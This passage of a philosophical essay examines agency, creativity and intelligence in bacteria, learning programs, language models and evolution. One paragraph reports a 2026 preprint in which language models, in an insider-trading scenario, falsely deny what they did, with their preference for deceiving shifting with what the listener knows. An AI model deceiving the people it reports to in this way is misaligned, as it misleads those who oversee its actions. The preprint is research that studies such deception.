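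An ordinary thermostat is interactive, but it changes state only when the temperature or the dial setting changes, so it fails the autonomy criterion. The bacterium tumbles even when nothing around it changes, and the program sometimes tries a random move, so both meet the criterion.

Whether they are adaptable depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who watches only the dot sees that its rule for moving changes over time. A programmer who can also see the table and the formula sees one fixed rule. *E. coli* gets used to a steady concentration and returns to its normal tumbling, which also looks like a change of rule to anyone who cannot see the chemistry inside the cell. This result is awkward because learning how something works should not turn it from an agent into a non-agent.

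The philosopher Leonard Dung offers a profile instead of a single verdict. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends to reach certain states and maintain them despite disturbances, so that attributing a goal to it helps to explain its behaviour.
- **Autonomy:** it can start acting without someone's deliberate intervention. Learning for itself raises its score.
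- **Efficacy:** it affects the world directly, without someone else's help.
- **Planning:** it has at least learnt that one thing can be useful as a step towards another.
- **Acting for reasons:** Dung's proposal is that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways.

Dung uses bacteria and reinforcement-learning systems among his examples. Extending both accounts to all three systems gives roughly these results:

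| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Corridor program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy (Floridi and Sanders) | No, unless it has a timer | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptability | Doubtful, since the owner turns the dial | Depends on the level | Depends on the level |
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy (Dung) | Very little | Some | Some, including learning |
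| Efficacy | Heats a real room | Moves and feeds itself | Low, since its world is simulated |
| Planning | None | None | Minimal |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | None |

Floridi and Sanders don't count a thermostat as an agent, but Dung counts it as a minimal one because it keeps the room near a certain temperature.

They disagree in the opposite direction about a toy robot that turns when it hits a wall, otherwise wanders at random, and occasionally reshuffles its rules for turning. The robot is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but it isn't trying to do anything. Dung treats goals as the basis of the other four dimensions, so he would not count it as an agent, which seems the better answer.

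Critics have pointed to other things that Floridi and Sanders count as agents too easily. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects to a broader definition in Floridi and Sanders's paper, under which anything that initiates a change in its surroundings is an agent, whether a person or an earthquake. The three criteria probably exclude the earthquake, because it doesn't revise its own rules.

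The accounts also differ on learning. Suppose an engineer freezes the corridor program's table once the program reliably finds the food. The dot still walks to the food as before, but the program can no longer change its rules, so it stops being adaptable. Dung requires only that the program learnt at some point which steps were useful, so its planning score stays the same.

Dung's profile also has a drawback, which is that we cannot use it to rank the corridor program against the bacterium, or even against the thermostat. He says that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, and the program scores lower on efficacy because it affects only a simulated corridor. Connecting it to a wheeled robot would raise its efficacy without changing its choices, which suggests that efficacy measures power more than agency.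 Dung accepts a similar consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He thinks their agency is diminished, although they score highly on every other dimension.

### Floridi's claim about language models

Thermostats and bacteria do little that seems intelligent. Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". His claim is bolder because it is about language models such as ChatGPT, which do things that people need intelligence to do.

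Floridi thinks models like ChatGPT process the form of a text without grasping its meaning. He judged ChatGPT's summary of the *Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student's, but it gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He still considers it a new kind of agent. A sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT learned to give better replies when its developers trained it with reinforcement learning.

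Striano remarks in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether ChatGPT is "without intelligence" depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence requires understanding, Floridi may be right. On the working definition, the summary is evidence that ChatGPT is intelligent, though the riddle is evidence against it. Overall, ChatGPT has a fair amount of intelligence by that definition, so it is a poor example of agency with little intelligence.

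The ChatGPT of 2023 was also a doubtful example of agency. It did nothing until someone typed a prompt, and its reinforcement learning took place before the public used it, so it arguably failed two of the criteria that Floridi had proposed with Sanders. One could choose a level of abstraction at which it passed, for instance by looking at how it produced each new word without further input from the user. But Dung argues that it lacked even minimal autonomy because it depended on prompts, and that it lacked efficacy because it could only output text.

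### Does the agency belong to the model and its user together?

Van Lier replies to Floridi that a language model does not produce meaningful text by itself. The user has to choose a prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections, all of which takes intelligence. Borrowing a concept from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, van Lier treats the model and the user as one collaborative agent that the user supervises. This agent has intelligence because it includes a person.

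This is right about where the goal comes from but less convincing about where the skill comes from. Someone who knows no Italian can ask for an Italian summary of Dante and get a good one, even though they can't check it. The user supplied the goal, but the ability to write the summary must have come from somewhere else.

Van Lier limits the argument to the models of the time, and it fits the AI agents of 2026 less well. People still set the goal for the groups of agents that Genewein and colleagues describe, but no longer write each prompt or supervise every act. If the work takes intelligence, the agents must now be supplying most of it. This weakens van Lier's argument but makes its conclusion, that such agency involves intelligence, more plausible. These systems are evidence for Floridi only if intelligence requires an understanding that they lack, and their success at tasks cannot settle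 that.

Van Lier also discusses self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses and controls a robot that tests them. Van Lier asks whether this is real autonomy or only higher-level automation, since the system works on a narrow range of experiments in ways its designers have largely fixed. Under the working definition, agency is a matter of degree, so a laboratory that chooses its next experiment based on the last one has more agency than one that works through a list.

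### Are language models agents at all?

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the other half of Floridi's claim. In their view, an agent must meet three conditions: it must produce and maintain itself (individuality), that process must give it its own standards of good and bad (normativity), and the agent, rather than its surroundings, must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry). A hospital patient doesn't meet the last condition when a nurse tends to their needs, because the nurse is the one acting.

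The bacterium meets all three conditions. A language model fails the first two, because engineers build and maintain it and the training process sets its standards. It only partly meets the third, because it produces output only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore reverse Floridi's phrase, calling such models "(collective) intelligence without agency", where "collective" refers to the many people whose writing the models learnt from.

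These conditions seem to pick out something other than agency in the working sense. They would exclude a robot that pursued one goal for decades if a factory had made it and a technician repaired it. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) distinguishes "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, from "agentic" systems, which are AI systems that give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. At present, perhaps only living things are agential. The two terms are useful, but "impression" undersells agentic systems, since a driverless taxi really does get its passenger across town.

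The progress of AI agents does not affect the first two conditions, because they are not about performance. An agent could pass every test of skill in 2026 and still not have made itself. Progress can affect interactional asymmetry, however. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal. A harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns, plays the role of the notes. They grant that such additions make the model more of a source of its own actions. In 2024 they could also point out that these systems lagged far behind people on tests of acting independently, but those results are a poor guide to the agents available now.

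A preprint by an independent researcher raises a different doubt, about whose goals a model pursues. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. In one scenario, a model may trade on inside information and must then report what it did. Only a false denial protects its gains, so if the model favours that over a false confession, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects its choice. Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without any such effect. Other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving.

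Shkolnikov argues that even this would not establish agency, because the prompt or the training data may have supplied the objective. A person who reads out a misleading script has not devised the deception. But the working definition allows an agent to pursue someone else's goal. A model whose preferences vary with what its listener knows also does more than read a script, because it responds to something that determines whether the deception would work. That takes a little agency and some intelligence, so it does not support Floridi's view either.

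### How much intelligence does agency need?

According to Dung, bacteria have goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, though they do not seem to be intelligent. He thinks that even minimal forms of planning and acting for reasons depend on "a non-trivial degree of intelligence".

The corridor program makes this doubtful for planning. It meets Dung's minimal standard because it has learnt to value a move that leads to a reward only later. Yet it consists of six numbers and a line of arithmetic, which most people would not call intelligent. So planning must require very little intelligence when the world is simple.

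The minimum intelligence needed for agency rises as the world gets more complicated. The corridor has three situations to learn about. If a program had to keep track of 40 yes-or-no facts, such as which doors were open, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 trillion. At one per second, the program would need about 35,000 years to encounter each of them once. It therefore can't rely on a table, and has to recognize that a new situation resembles an old one and infer what will work, which is intelligence on the working definition.

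A program also needs more than a table to change its behavior without first making a mistake. Dung distinguishes habitual control, which relies on stored values for actions, from goal-directed control, which works out what an action would lead to and how good that would be. The corridor program is habitual. If the food became poisonous, the program would keep fetching it until punishments had lowered the stored values. A program with a map of the corridor and a separate value for the food could stop as soon as that value fell. Psychologists test animals for this difference by making a food less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it.

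Long tasks require still more intelligence if mistakes do serious damage. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an AI system that gets 98% of a cake recipe right and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a job has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins everything, the chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The bacterium in the simplified example spends a third of its time swimming the wrong way, but it detects this within seconds and loses almost nothing. An agent can therefore be wrong often and still do well if feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to undo, but otherwise it has to foresee its mistakes.

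Agency also depends on memory, which is distinct from intelligence. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a language model secretly picks a number from 1 to 10, replies "DONE", and later reveals it. If someone replays the game with all randomness switched off until the final question, the model reaches that question in the same state each time. If it then names different numbers, it cannot have settled on one earlier. An intelligent model may thus be unable to keep even a trivial private commitment. A harness that let it write down "7" would solve the problem without improving its reasoning.

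Acting for reasons is the form of agency that requires the most intelligence. Dung's examples are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals. He thinks a reinforcement-learning program that chooses by predicting outcomes and weighing their values shows only goal-directed control, though he discusses the view that it acts for reasons. Someone who reserves the word "agency" for acting for reasons in his sense will conclude that agency always requires considerable intelligence, but on the working definition the bacterium is an agent without it.

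Each kind of goal requires some minimum intelligence, but intelligence beyond that minimum need not bring more agency. A two-year-old has more agency than Mr. M, the man who nearly drowned in his pool, though Mr. M could solve far harder problems when prompted. The child starts things all day without encouragement, while Mr. M stayed in bed. But however determined the child is, they could not run a year-long research project, because that requires anticipating problems months ahead.

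## Does creativity require an agent?

The working definition of creativity does not require that someone made the thing on purpose. Many philosophers think creativity does require this, which would rule out creativity without agency by definition.

### The intentional agency condition

In their preprint *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this requirement the intentional agency condition and argue against it. They use "intentional agency" to mean acting according to consciously represented goals.

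Berys Gaut, the condition's leading defender, supports it with an imaginary accident. While walking through a studio, you knock over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut thinks it would be wrong to call either you or the painting creative, because you didn't mean to make it. He also denies that a tree with an elegant and distinctive canopy is creative. The tree has no beliefs or desires, so it isn't acting at all, let alone acting creatively. Snowflakes fail the condition for the same reason, however beautiful and varied they are.

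In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue more generally that whether something is creative depends partly on the process behind it. They say that to call someone creative is to praise them, and that people don't deserve praise for things they aren't responsible for. They also point out that we tend to justify calling something creative by describing how it came about. Finally, they ask us to imagine possible worlds without agency, and expect us to agree that those worlds contain no creativity either.

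In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, an article for the website IAI, the same two philosophers apply this view to pictures that AI systems made from short prompts, such as "A painting of humanity surviving artificial intelligence, by Greg Rutkowski". They think real creativity has to express agency, though they expect most readers to see the pictures as expressions of creativity at first.

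The argument from praise is persuasive when "creative" is a compliment to a person. But we also admire things, such as sunsets, without giving anyone credit for them, and "creative" might sometimes express that kind of admiration.

Intentional agency is also different from agency on the working definition. Suppose Mr. M, the man who nearly drowned in his pool, makes up a good limerick because his daughter asks for one. He would never have started without her, so he has very little agency on the working definition, but he wrote the limerick on purpose and so meets the condition. A group of AI agents that works for days towards a goal has much more agency on the working definition, yet it fails the condition if none of the agents is conscious. So even if Gaut is right, a highly creative mind could have little initiative, because the condition excludes only things that have no conscious goals.

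### Evidence from books and newspapers

Defenders of the condition often appeal to what sounds natural in ordinary English. Pearson and colleagues reply that ordinary English is changing. They searched Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022 for the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates", and found that "AI creates" rose sharply from about 2017. The phrase also became more common between 2010 and 2022 in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines. They infer that writers are increasingly willing to attribute creativity to AI, although AI lacks intentional agency.

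This is fairly weak evidence. The words "AI creates" can be followed by "art", but also by "jobs" or "confusion", and a flood creates confusion without being creative. The phrase would also become more common if books simply mentioned AI more often, even if people's views of what AI could do stayed the same. Both searches stop in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

Pearson and colleagues accept that some uses may be metaphorical, unreflective or ironic. They claim only that the trend weakens the idea that competent speakers share a stable intuition against creative machines. The share of writing about AI that literally describes it as creative would support that claim better.

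### What is the word "creative" for?

Pearson and colleagues think the core function of the word "creative" is to help us find and encourage sources of new and valuable things. Their main argument is that people with a reputation for creativity are more likely to win promotions, and projects that seem creative attract money.

On this view, the intentional agency condition used to be useful because it stopped people from rewarding accidents. There is little point in giving a stipend to someone who has knocked over some paints, since they probably couldn't do it again. Pythagoras is said to have sacrificed an ox to the muses whenever he made a discovery, which did nothing to bring about the next one. But money spent on generative AI can lead to more output that is new and valuable, so refusing to call the AI creative may discourage worthwhile investment.

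Pearson and colleagues also cite evidence of bias. In several studies, people rated a work lower when they believed AI had made it than when they believed a person had or didn't know its source. In some of these studies, participants preferred the AI's work when the labels were missing or false.

Pearson and colleagues propose replacing the intentional agency condition with a consistency requirement. On their definition, an object is creative if it is new, valuable and produced by a system that can consistently generate such objects. This excludes the spilt paint and includes many AI systems. By "consistently" they mean that we have good grounds to expect more such objects, so a novelist who dies after one great book can still qualify.

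The functional argument has a gap, because we can invest in something without calling it creative. If the sea regularly washes driftwood in new and beautiful shapes onto a beach, a collector may happily pay to visit every month. Her visits are a good investment even if she would never call the sea creative. Yet the sea seems to count as creative under the proposed definition. Pearson and colleagues might accept this, since they welcome the idea of creative natural processes, but many people would take it as a reason to require more than consistency.

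The evidence of bias doesn't quite count against the condition either. Someone who accepts the condition can judge an AI picture original and beautiful and still deny that it is creative. The studies of labels don't settle whether people who hold this view undervalue such pictures as a result.

Still, Pearson and colleagues are right that we don't need intentions to deal with the spilt paint, because we can apply the working definition by counting good results per attempt. A clumsy visitor who gets one good painting from every 10,000 spills has almost no creativity, while an image generator that gets one good picture from every 20 attempts has much more. Both figures are invented, but neither depends on what anybody intended.

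### Where the critics keep the condition

Pearson and colleagues want to keep the condition in some settings. Psychologists who study human creativity need to know their data come from people acting on purpose, because a chatbot's answers would mislead them. Courts need to establish intention before holding someone responsible for an ingenious fraud. People also expect a love letter or a eulogy to express what its author feels, so one written by ChatGPT would be as unwelcome as one written by a ghostwriter. Similarly, part of a van Gogh's value is that it shows how an actual person saw and struggled with the world. By contrast, if a language model discovered a cure for cancer, hardly anyone would mind that the cure didn't express sincere feelings.

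These are sensible distinctions, but they don't require a second definition of creativity. In court, intention matters for blame, but the fraud would be just as ingenious if nobody were to blame for it. The psychologists are choosing whom to study. Pearson and colleagues themselves explain that the love letter loses its value if it is insincere, so an insincere letter isn't creative under the standard definition, which already requires value.

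### A less demanding kind of agency

Another way to defend creative AI is to accept that creativity requires agency but argue that the agency can be minimal. Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, examines an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Creativity requires agency.
2. Agency is the capacity for intentional action.
3. Intentional action requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
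4. AI systems don't have mental states.
5. So AI systems cannot be creative.

People who disagree with critics of AI creativity usually dispute step 4, because they think machines might have beliefs. Helliwell instead questions the link between creativity and intentional action. She argues that a minimal teleological account of agency, which explains agency in terms of ends or purposes, can satisfy philosophers' reasons for including agency in creativity.

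This requirement would rule out the studio accident, because a falling pot of paint isn't directed towards anything. An image generator that refines a picture until it fits the prompt might well meet it.

Gaut's tree is harder to exclude. Its branches grow towards the light, which partly determines the shape of its canopy. If the tree is excluded because its growth is directed towards light and not elegance, the same reasoning could exclude the image generator, since its training may have directed it towards matching captions and not originality. An account of agency weak enough to include machines without minds will probably include some plants as well. That may be acceptable, but the agency requirement would then no longer exclude things like the tree, which Gaut wanted it to exclude.

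Gaut's account also requires "flair", which roughly means that the maker draws on skill or understanding. In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell concludes that AI can have flair if skill is enough, although she considers whether flair is inseparable from agency. Skill describes what a system can do, so it is closer to intelligence than to agency. For example, a chess program can play skillfully from a position that someone else set up.

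### Output and process

The intentional agency condition is about how something is made, whereas newness and value are properties of the result. As Franceschelli and Musolesi observe, much of the disagreement about creative AI comes from people talking about different things. Someone who calls a language model's poem creative may mean only that it is new and good, while someone who disagrees may mean that the model had nothing to express.

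But the creative process involves more than intention. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a common account in which a problem arises, the creator generates possible responses, and the creator evaluates them and tries again until one succeeds. They also include the social setting, because creators respond to earlier works and influence later ones. A program can generate and test responses without a conscious goal, so it can carry out part of the creative process without intentional agency.

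Franceschelli and Musolesi also distinguish the creativity of a product from the creativity of the steps that led to it. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew. Conversely, someone may combine familiar ingredients by ordinary steps and make a dish that nobody has tasted before.

The distinction helps explain the role of accidents in creativity. Suppose a painter accidentally drips blue on to a portrait, sees that it improves the face, and leaves it there. The drip was as accidental as Gaut's spill, but most people would still call the portrait creative, because the painter recognised a good accident and kept it. This suggests that the source of a new idea matters less than whether something selects the good ones. Natural selection also keeps good accidents, but without the painter's deliberation.

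### Natural selection

Organisms vary, partly because of random errors in copying their genes. Some variations happen to help organisms survive and reproduce, and these tend to become more common as offspring inherit them. Over many generations this process has produced wings, eyes and the camouflage of the octopus. These were new when they appeared and are good of their kind, though as far as biologists can tell nobody intended them.

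The individual variations are accidents, but natural selection as a whole is very different from spilling paint. Suppose a useful organ depends on 20 features, each of which can be right or wrong, and all 20 start out wrong. A process that set every feature at random each time would need about a million attempts on average, because there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements. A process that changed one randomly chosen feature at a time, and kept the change only if it helped, would need about 72. So natural selection can produce good designs fairly reliably, and Pearson and colleagues count it as creative by their test of consistency.

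Currie and Turner (2022), in *Creativity Without Agency*, use evolution to argue that creativity and praiseworthiness can be separated with little loss. They accept for the sake of argument that evolutionary processes are not agents, but say these processes still have many of the characteristics and much of the value that we associate with creativity. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, likewise write of natural evolution's "profuse creativity" and "lack of volitional guidance", without treating the two as conflicting.

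Natural selection also weakens Paul and Stokes's argument about worlds without agency. A planet where plants evolved but animals never did could have sycamore seeds that spin as they fall, which carries them further from the tree, and cacti that store water for months. People who think only minds create will say the planet contains no creativity, but people who find the seeds ingenious may disagree. The thought experiment gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

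Gaut's supporters could reply that evolution only looks creative, as a river can look as if it is searching for the sea. The comparison fails because a river just follows whatever path downhill is open to it, while evolution produces many variations and accumulates the ones that work. Evolution has no awareness of what it is doing, but whether that matters depends on whether one wants "creative" to describe the maker's experience or its ability to make things.

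One could instead argue that natural selection is an agent. It might pass the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, as a training process can, because it produces different animals in different surroundings. But it has no conscious goals, so this argument doesn't defend the intentional agency condition. Natural selection also has very little agency on the working definition, because it cannot plan. It doesn't favour a worse wing today even if a better one could develop from it later.

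The figure of 72 attempts therefore depends on the generous assumption that each correct feature helps as soon as it appears. If the first few harmed the organism, selection would tend to remove them, and the useful organ might never develop.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when attempts that seem to get closer to the goal lead to a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart is the obvious way to get free, but it tightens the trap, and you have to push them together first. A program that keeps whatever has come closest to the goal will often fail at such problems. Lehman and Stanley tried a method called novelty search, which ignores the goal and keeps whatever is most different from before.

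They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and a program evolved the networks by copying the successful ones with random changes. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which networks to copy:

- **Goal-based search** favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the goal.
- **Novelty search** favoured networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished. The program kept an archive of unusual finishing points and compared each new one with its nearest neighbours.
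- **Random selection** gave each network a random score.

In a simplified version of the novelty score, a robot whose three nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 4 metres away scores 3, the average of those distances. A robot that finishes alone in a distant corner gets a higher score, even if the corner is far from the goal.

Both of the original mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there. Lehman and Stanley also tried a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

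| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search and goal-based search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than random selection. Its robots crowded into the dead ends, because any robot that left would finish further from the goal and get a lower score. Under novelty search, finishing in a dead end no longer earned a high score once several robots had done so, so the program favoured robots that finished in other places, some of which were on the way to the goal.

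The results show that a process can find a useful solution without aiming at it. This is a problem for the view that a creator must have the product in mind, at least in outline. But much of the value of novelty search's output depended on choices that Lehman and Stanley made. They checked whether each robot had reached the goal, and without that check nothing would have distinguished the winning robot from the others in the archive. They also counted two robots as different if they finished in different places, which makes sense for a maze. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, the program treated robots on opposite sides of the maze as identical if they were equally far from it, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

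The walls also helped, because a robot inside a closed maze can reach many of the unvisited places only by learning to steer round obstacles. With two outer walls gone, a robot could keep finishing in new places by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything useful. Novelty search thus reliably produces new things, but how many of them are valuable depends heavily on the surroundings.

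A defender of the intentional agency condition could say that Lehman and Stanley were the real creators, because they intended to find a robot that could solve the maze. Pearson and colleagues have a good answer to a similar point about people who write prompts for AI. Napoleon asked Jacques-Louis David to paint him "calm on a fiery horse", but nobody thinks this makes Napoleon the creator of the painting. Lehman and Stanley did more than Napoleon, and they deserve credit for designing the whole procedure, but they didn't work out how to steer through the maze. The program found a way, and it has very little agency. It pursues novelty in a sense, but it cannot plan or choose to pursue anything else.

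### A survey about agency and creativity

People who aren't philosophers also seem to connect creativity with agency. *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023) describes a July 2021 online survey of 161 people. Participants read two short scenarios, one about painting a picture and one about discovering a vaccine. Moruzzi varied details such as whether a human, an AI system or a team of both did the work. Participants then rated the agency and creativity of the painter or discoverer, and how far it deserved to count as the author.

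The more agency participants attributed to someone or something, the more creativity they attributed to it. In both scenarios, they rated AI systems as significantly less agentic and less creative than humans who did the same task. When a human and an AI system worked together, most participants who commented described the AI as a "tool" rather than a collaborator. Moruzzi notes that people might answer differently now, because the survey predates the surge of interest in generative AI.

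The survey measured opinions about agency and creativity, not agency and creativity themselves. If people who think a wine is expensive also tend to think it tastes good, we learn something about drinkers, but we would need a blind tasting to find out whether expensive wine is better. In the survey, the word "human" in a scenario could have raised both ratings, and the word "AI" could have lowered both. That alone would produce a correlation, even if learning that a particular painter had more agency didn't change how creative people thought the painter was.

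People's opinions have some bearing here, because the meaning of "creative" depends at least partly on how competent speakers use it. Pearson and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they count phrases in books. But even a strong correlation does not show that creativity requires agency. A more direct test of the intentional agency condition would be to ask people whether something with no agency at all would be creative if it regularly produced new and valuable things. Their answers would still be evidence only of how people use the word, not of whether such a thing could exist, which is what matters for the eight combinations.

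### Agents that use only known methods

The reverse case, agency without much creativity, is less controversial. A locksmith might run her own business for 30 years, finding customers, planning her week, ordering parts before they run out, and going back the next morning to any lock she couldn't open the evening before. She has plenty of agency and probably a fair amount of intelligence, but she opens every lock by a method from the manual and has never come up with a new one.

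An agent with no creativity at all is hard to find, because situations rarely repeat exactly. If the locksmith has ten jobs in a day, she can do them in 3,628,800 different orders, so she may well choose one she has never used before. The order is new, and it is valuable if it saves her an hour of driving. But the novelty is trivial, and it wouldn't surprise anyone in the way Boden thinks a creative idea should. Calling her creativity low is more accurate than saying she has none.

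Agents of this kind do well when the known methods work. If a lock isn't in the manual, the locksmith may try each of her methods, try them all again more carefully, and start over the next day. Goal-based search did much the same in the hard maze. In 37 runs, it kept selecting robots that finished near the goal but never produced one that reached it. Persisting with the same method would not have helped, because the way out first led away from the goal.

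## Is creativity just intelligence applied to invention?

If an engineer finds a working design for a quieter hand dryer that nobody has thought of before, we call her creative, but we could equally say that she is good at solving problems. On this reductive view, a creative solution is just a good answer to an open-ended problem, and creativity is not a separate attribute from intelligence. Calcagni's definition of creativity as intelligence applied to making artefacts is one version of this view. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fair number of intelligence researchers also regard the ability to produce varied ideas as part of intelligence.

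A good answer doesn't have to be new. Oiling a squeaky hinge is a good solution, but not a creative one. Supporters of the reductive view can reply that creativity is skill at problems that require something new. Almost any creative act fits that description, so the view is hard to refute by example. But it does suggest that people who are good at problems with one right answer should also be good at problems that require something new. If they often aren't, using one word for both abilities hides a real difference.

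### Generating ideas and judging them

A common reply is that invention takes two processes, generating candidates and judging them, and that either can fail while the other works. Suppose a brother and sister are naming their café. The brother fills three pages with names, one of them excellent, but chooses a dreadful one. His sister could think only of "The Café" on her own, but she would have picked the excellent name from his list at once.

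The example shows that creativity has parts, but not that it is separate from intelligence. Solving a crossword clue also involves thinking of possible words and checking them against the clue, and nobody concludes that crosswords require an attribute besides intelligence. The reply works only if people who are good at generating new ideas are not always the ones who are good at ordinary problems, which psychologists can test.

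### Uses for a shoe

They usually do so with divergent-thinking tests, which ask for many answers to a question instead of a single correct one. The most common is the Alternate Uses Task. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which participants had two minutes to name as many original uses as they could for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe.

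Suppose someone suggests using a shoe as a hammer, a doorstop, a paperweight, a plant pot and a nesting box. The fluency score is the number of relevant ideas, here five. The flexibility score is the number of different kinds of idea. A scorer might count three, because the doorstop and the paperweight both use the shoe's weight, and the plant pot and the nesting box both use it as a container.

Originality is harder to score. Some researchers count an idea as original if nobody else in the sample had it, but the nesting box might be unique among 20 people and not among 2,000. People who list more ideas are also more likely to hit on a rare one, so the number of rare ideas partly measures fluency. Gerwig and colleagues excluded 444 of their 1,293 correlations to avoid this overlap. Other researchers ask judges to rate the ideas, for instance on a five-point scale.

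Even a well-scored test covers only part of creativity. Thinking of a nesting box is much easier than making one that a bird will use. A person's list of uses for a shoe is also weak evidence of whether they could write a good novel.

### How strong is the correlation?

In 2005 Kim pooled 21 studies with 45,880 participants, according to a summary by the IQ-test publisher RIOT IQ (2026). The average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.174. Gerwig and colleagues later pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies, with 34,610 participants, and found a correlation of 0.25.

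Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is 3% for Kim's figure and about 6% for the later one. Predicting people's divergent-thinking scores from their intelligence scores would therefore make the average squared error only 3% to 6% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. If both abilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.25, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence are also above average in divergent thinking, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

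One objection is that unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are, because when luck affects scores on both tests, the scores match less well than the abilities do. Gerwig and colleagues correct for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. When a study did not report reliabilities, they used the averages, 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence. The same correction would raise Kim's figure to 0.174 / √(0.78 × 0.79), or about 0.22. Gerwig and colleagues conclude that the correction could explain why their estimate is higher than Kim's, since studies from before and after 2005 did not differ significantly.

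Random error cannot plausibly have reduced a perfect correlation to 0.174. For that to happen, both tests would need reliabilities of around 0.17, which would make their scores mostly noise.

Narrow tests are a more serious problem. A cobbler may think of many uses for a shoe without being especially creative about anything else, and correcting for random error doesn't remove that advantage. Using a wider range of tests helps. Weiss and colleagues cite studies that estimate the correlation at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and Gerwig and colleagues cite one that found a correlation of 0.63 between general intelligence and creative thinking.

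| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's meta-analysis | 0.174 | 3% |
| Gerwig and colleagues, corrected for unreliability | 0.25 | 6% |
| Typical of the studies cited by Weiss and colleagues | 0.45 | 20% |
| Highest figure cited by Gerwig and colleagues | 0.63 | 40% |

The correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking also depends on how researchers run and score the tests. Gerwig and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 when researchers counted ideas. It was higher when they scored originality, and highest when they also told participants to be creative. This gives the reductive view some support, because intelligence seems to matter more when people have to judge their ideas as well as produce them. But when researchers presented the test as a game, the correlation was not statistically significant. Perhaps some people do badly on any formal test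 because they are nervous, which would make intelligence and divergent thinking look more closely related than they are.

Even a correlation of 0.63 leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. Some of that will reflect knowledge, mood or interest in the task, so not all of it should be attributed to creativity as a separate trait. But the figures are evidence against the simplest reductive view, on which tests of creativity and intelligence should rank people in nearly the same order.

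Creativity could still be one part of intelligence, even if the two are imperfectly correlated. Vocabulary and spatial reasoning are also imperfectly correlated, but psychologists usually count both as parts of intelligence because they share a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Weiss and colleagues point out that most models of intelligence have included creative ability in the same way. In *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) tested this by giving people an intelligence test and two divergent-thinking tests. They compared nine models, chosen in advance, of how the scores might be related. None fitted well, so it remains unclear whether the tests measure the same thing.

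### The threshold hypothesis

The correlation could also be weak overall but stronger over part of the range of intelligence. According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity up to a point, which researchers often put at an IQ of 120, but makes little difference above it.

Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, looked for such a threshold without fixing its position in advance. They used segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the lower part of the range of intelligence scores and another to the upper part, with the breakpoint placed where it best fits the data. According to Weiss and colleagues, the thresholds in this sample of 297 adults were equivalent to IQs of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for originality and 120 for a measure called creative fluency. The study found no threshold for real-life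 creative achievement.

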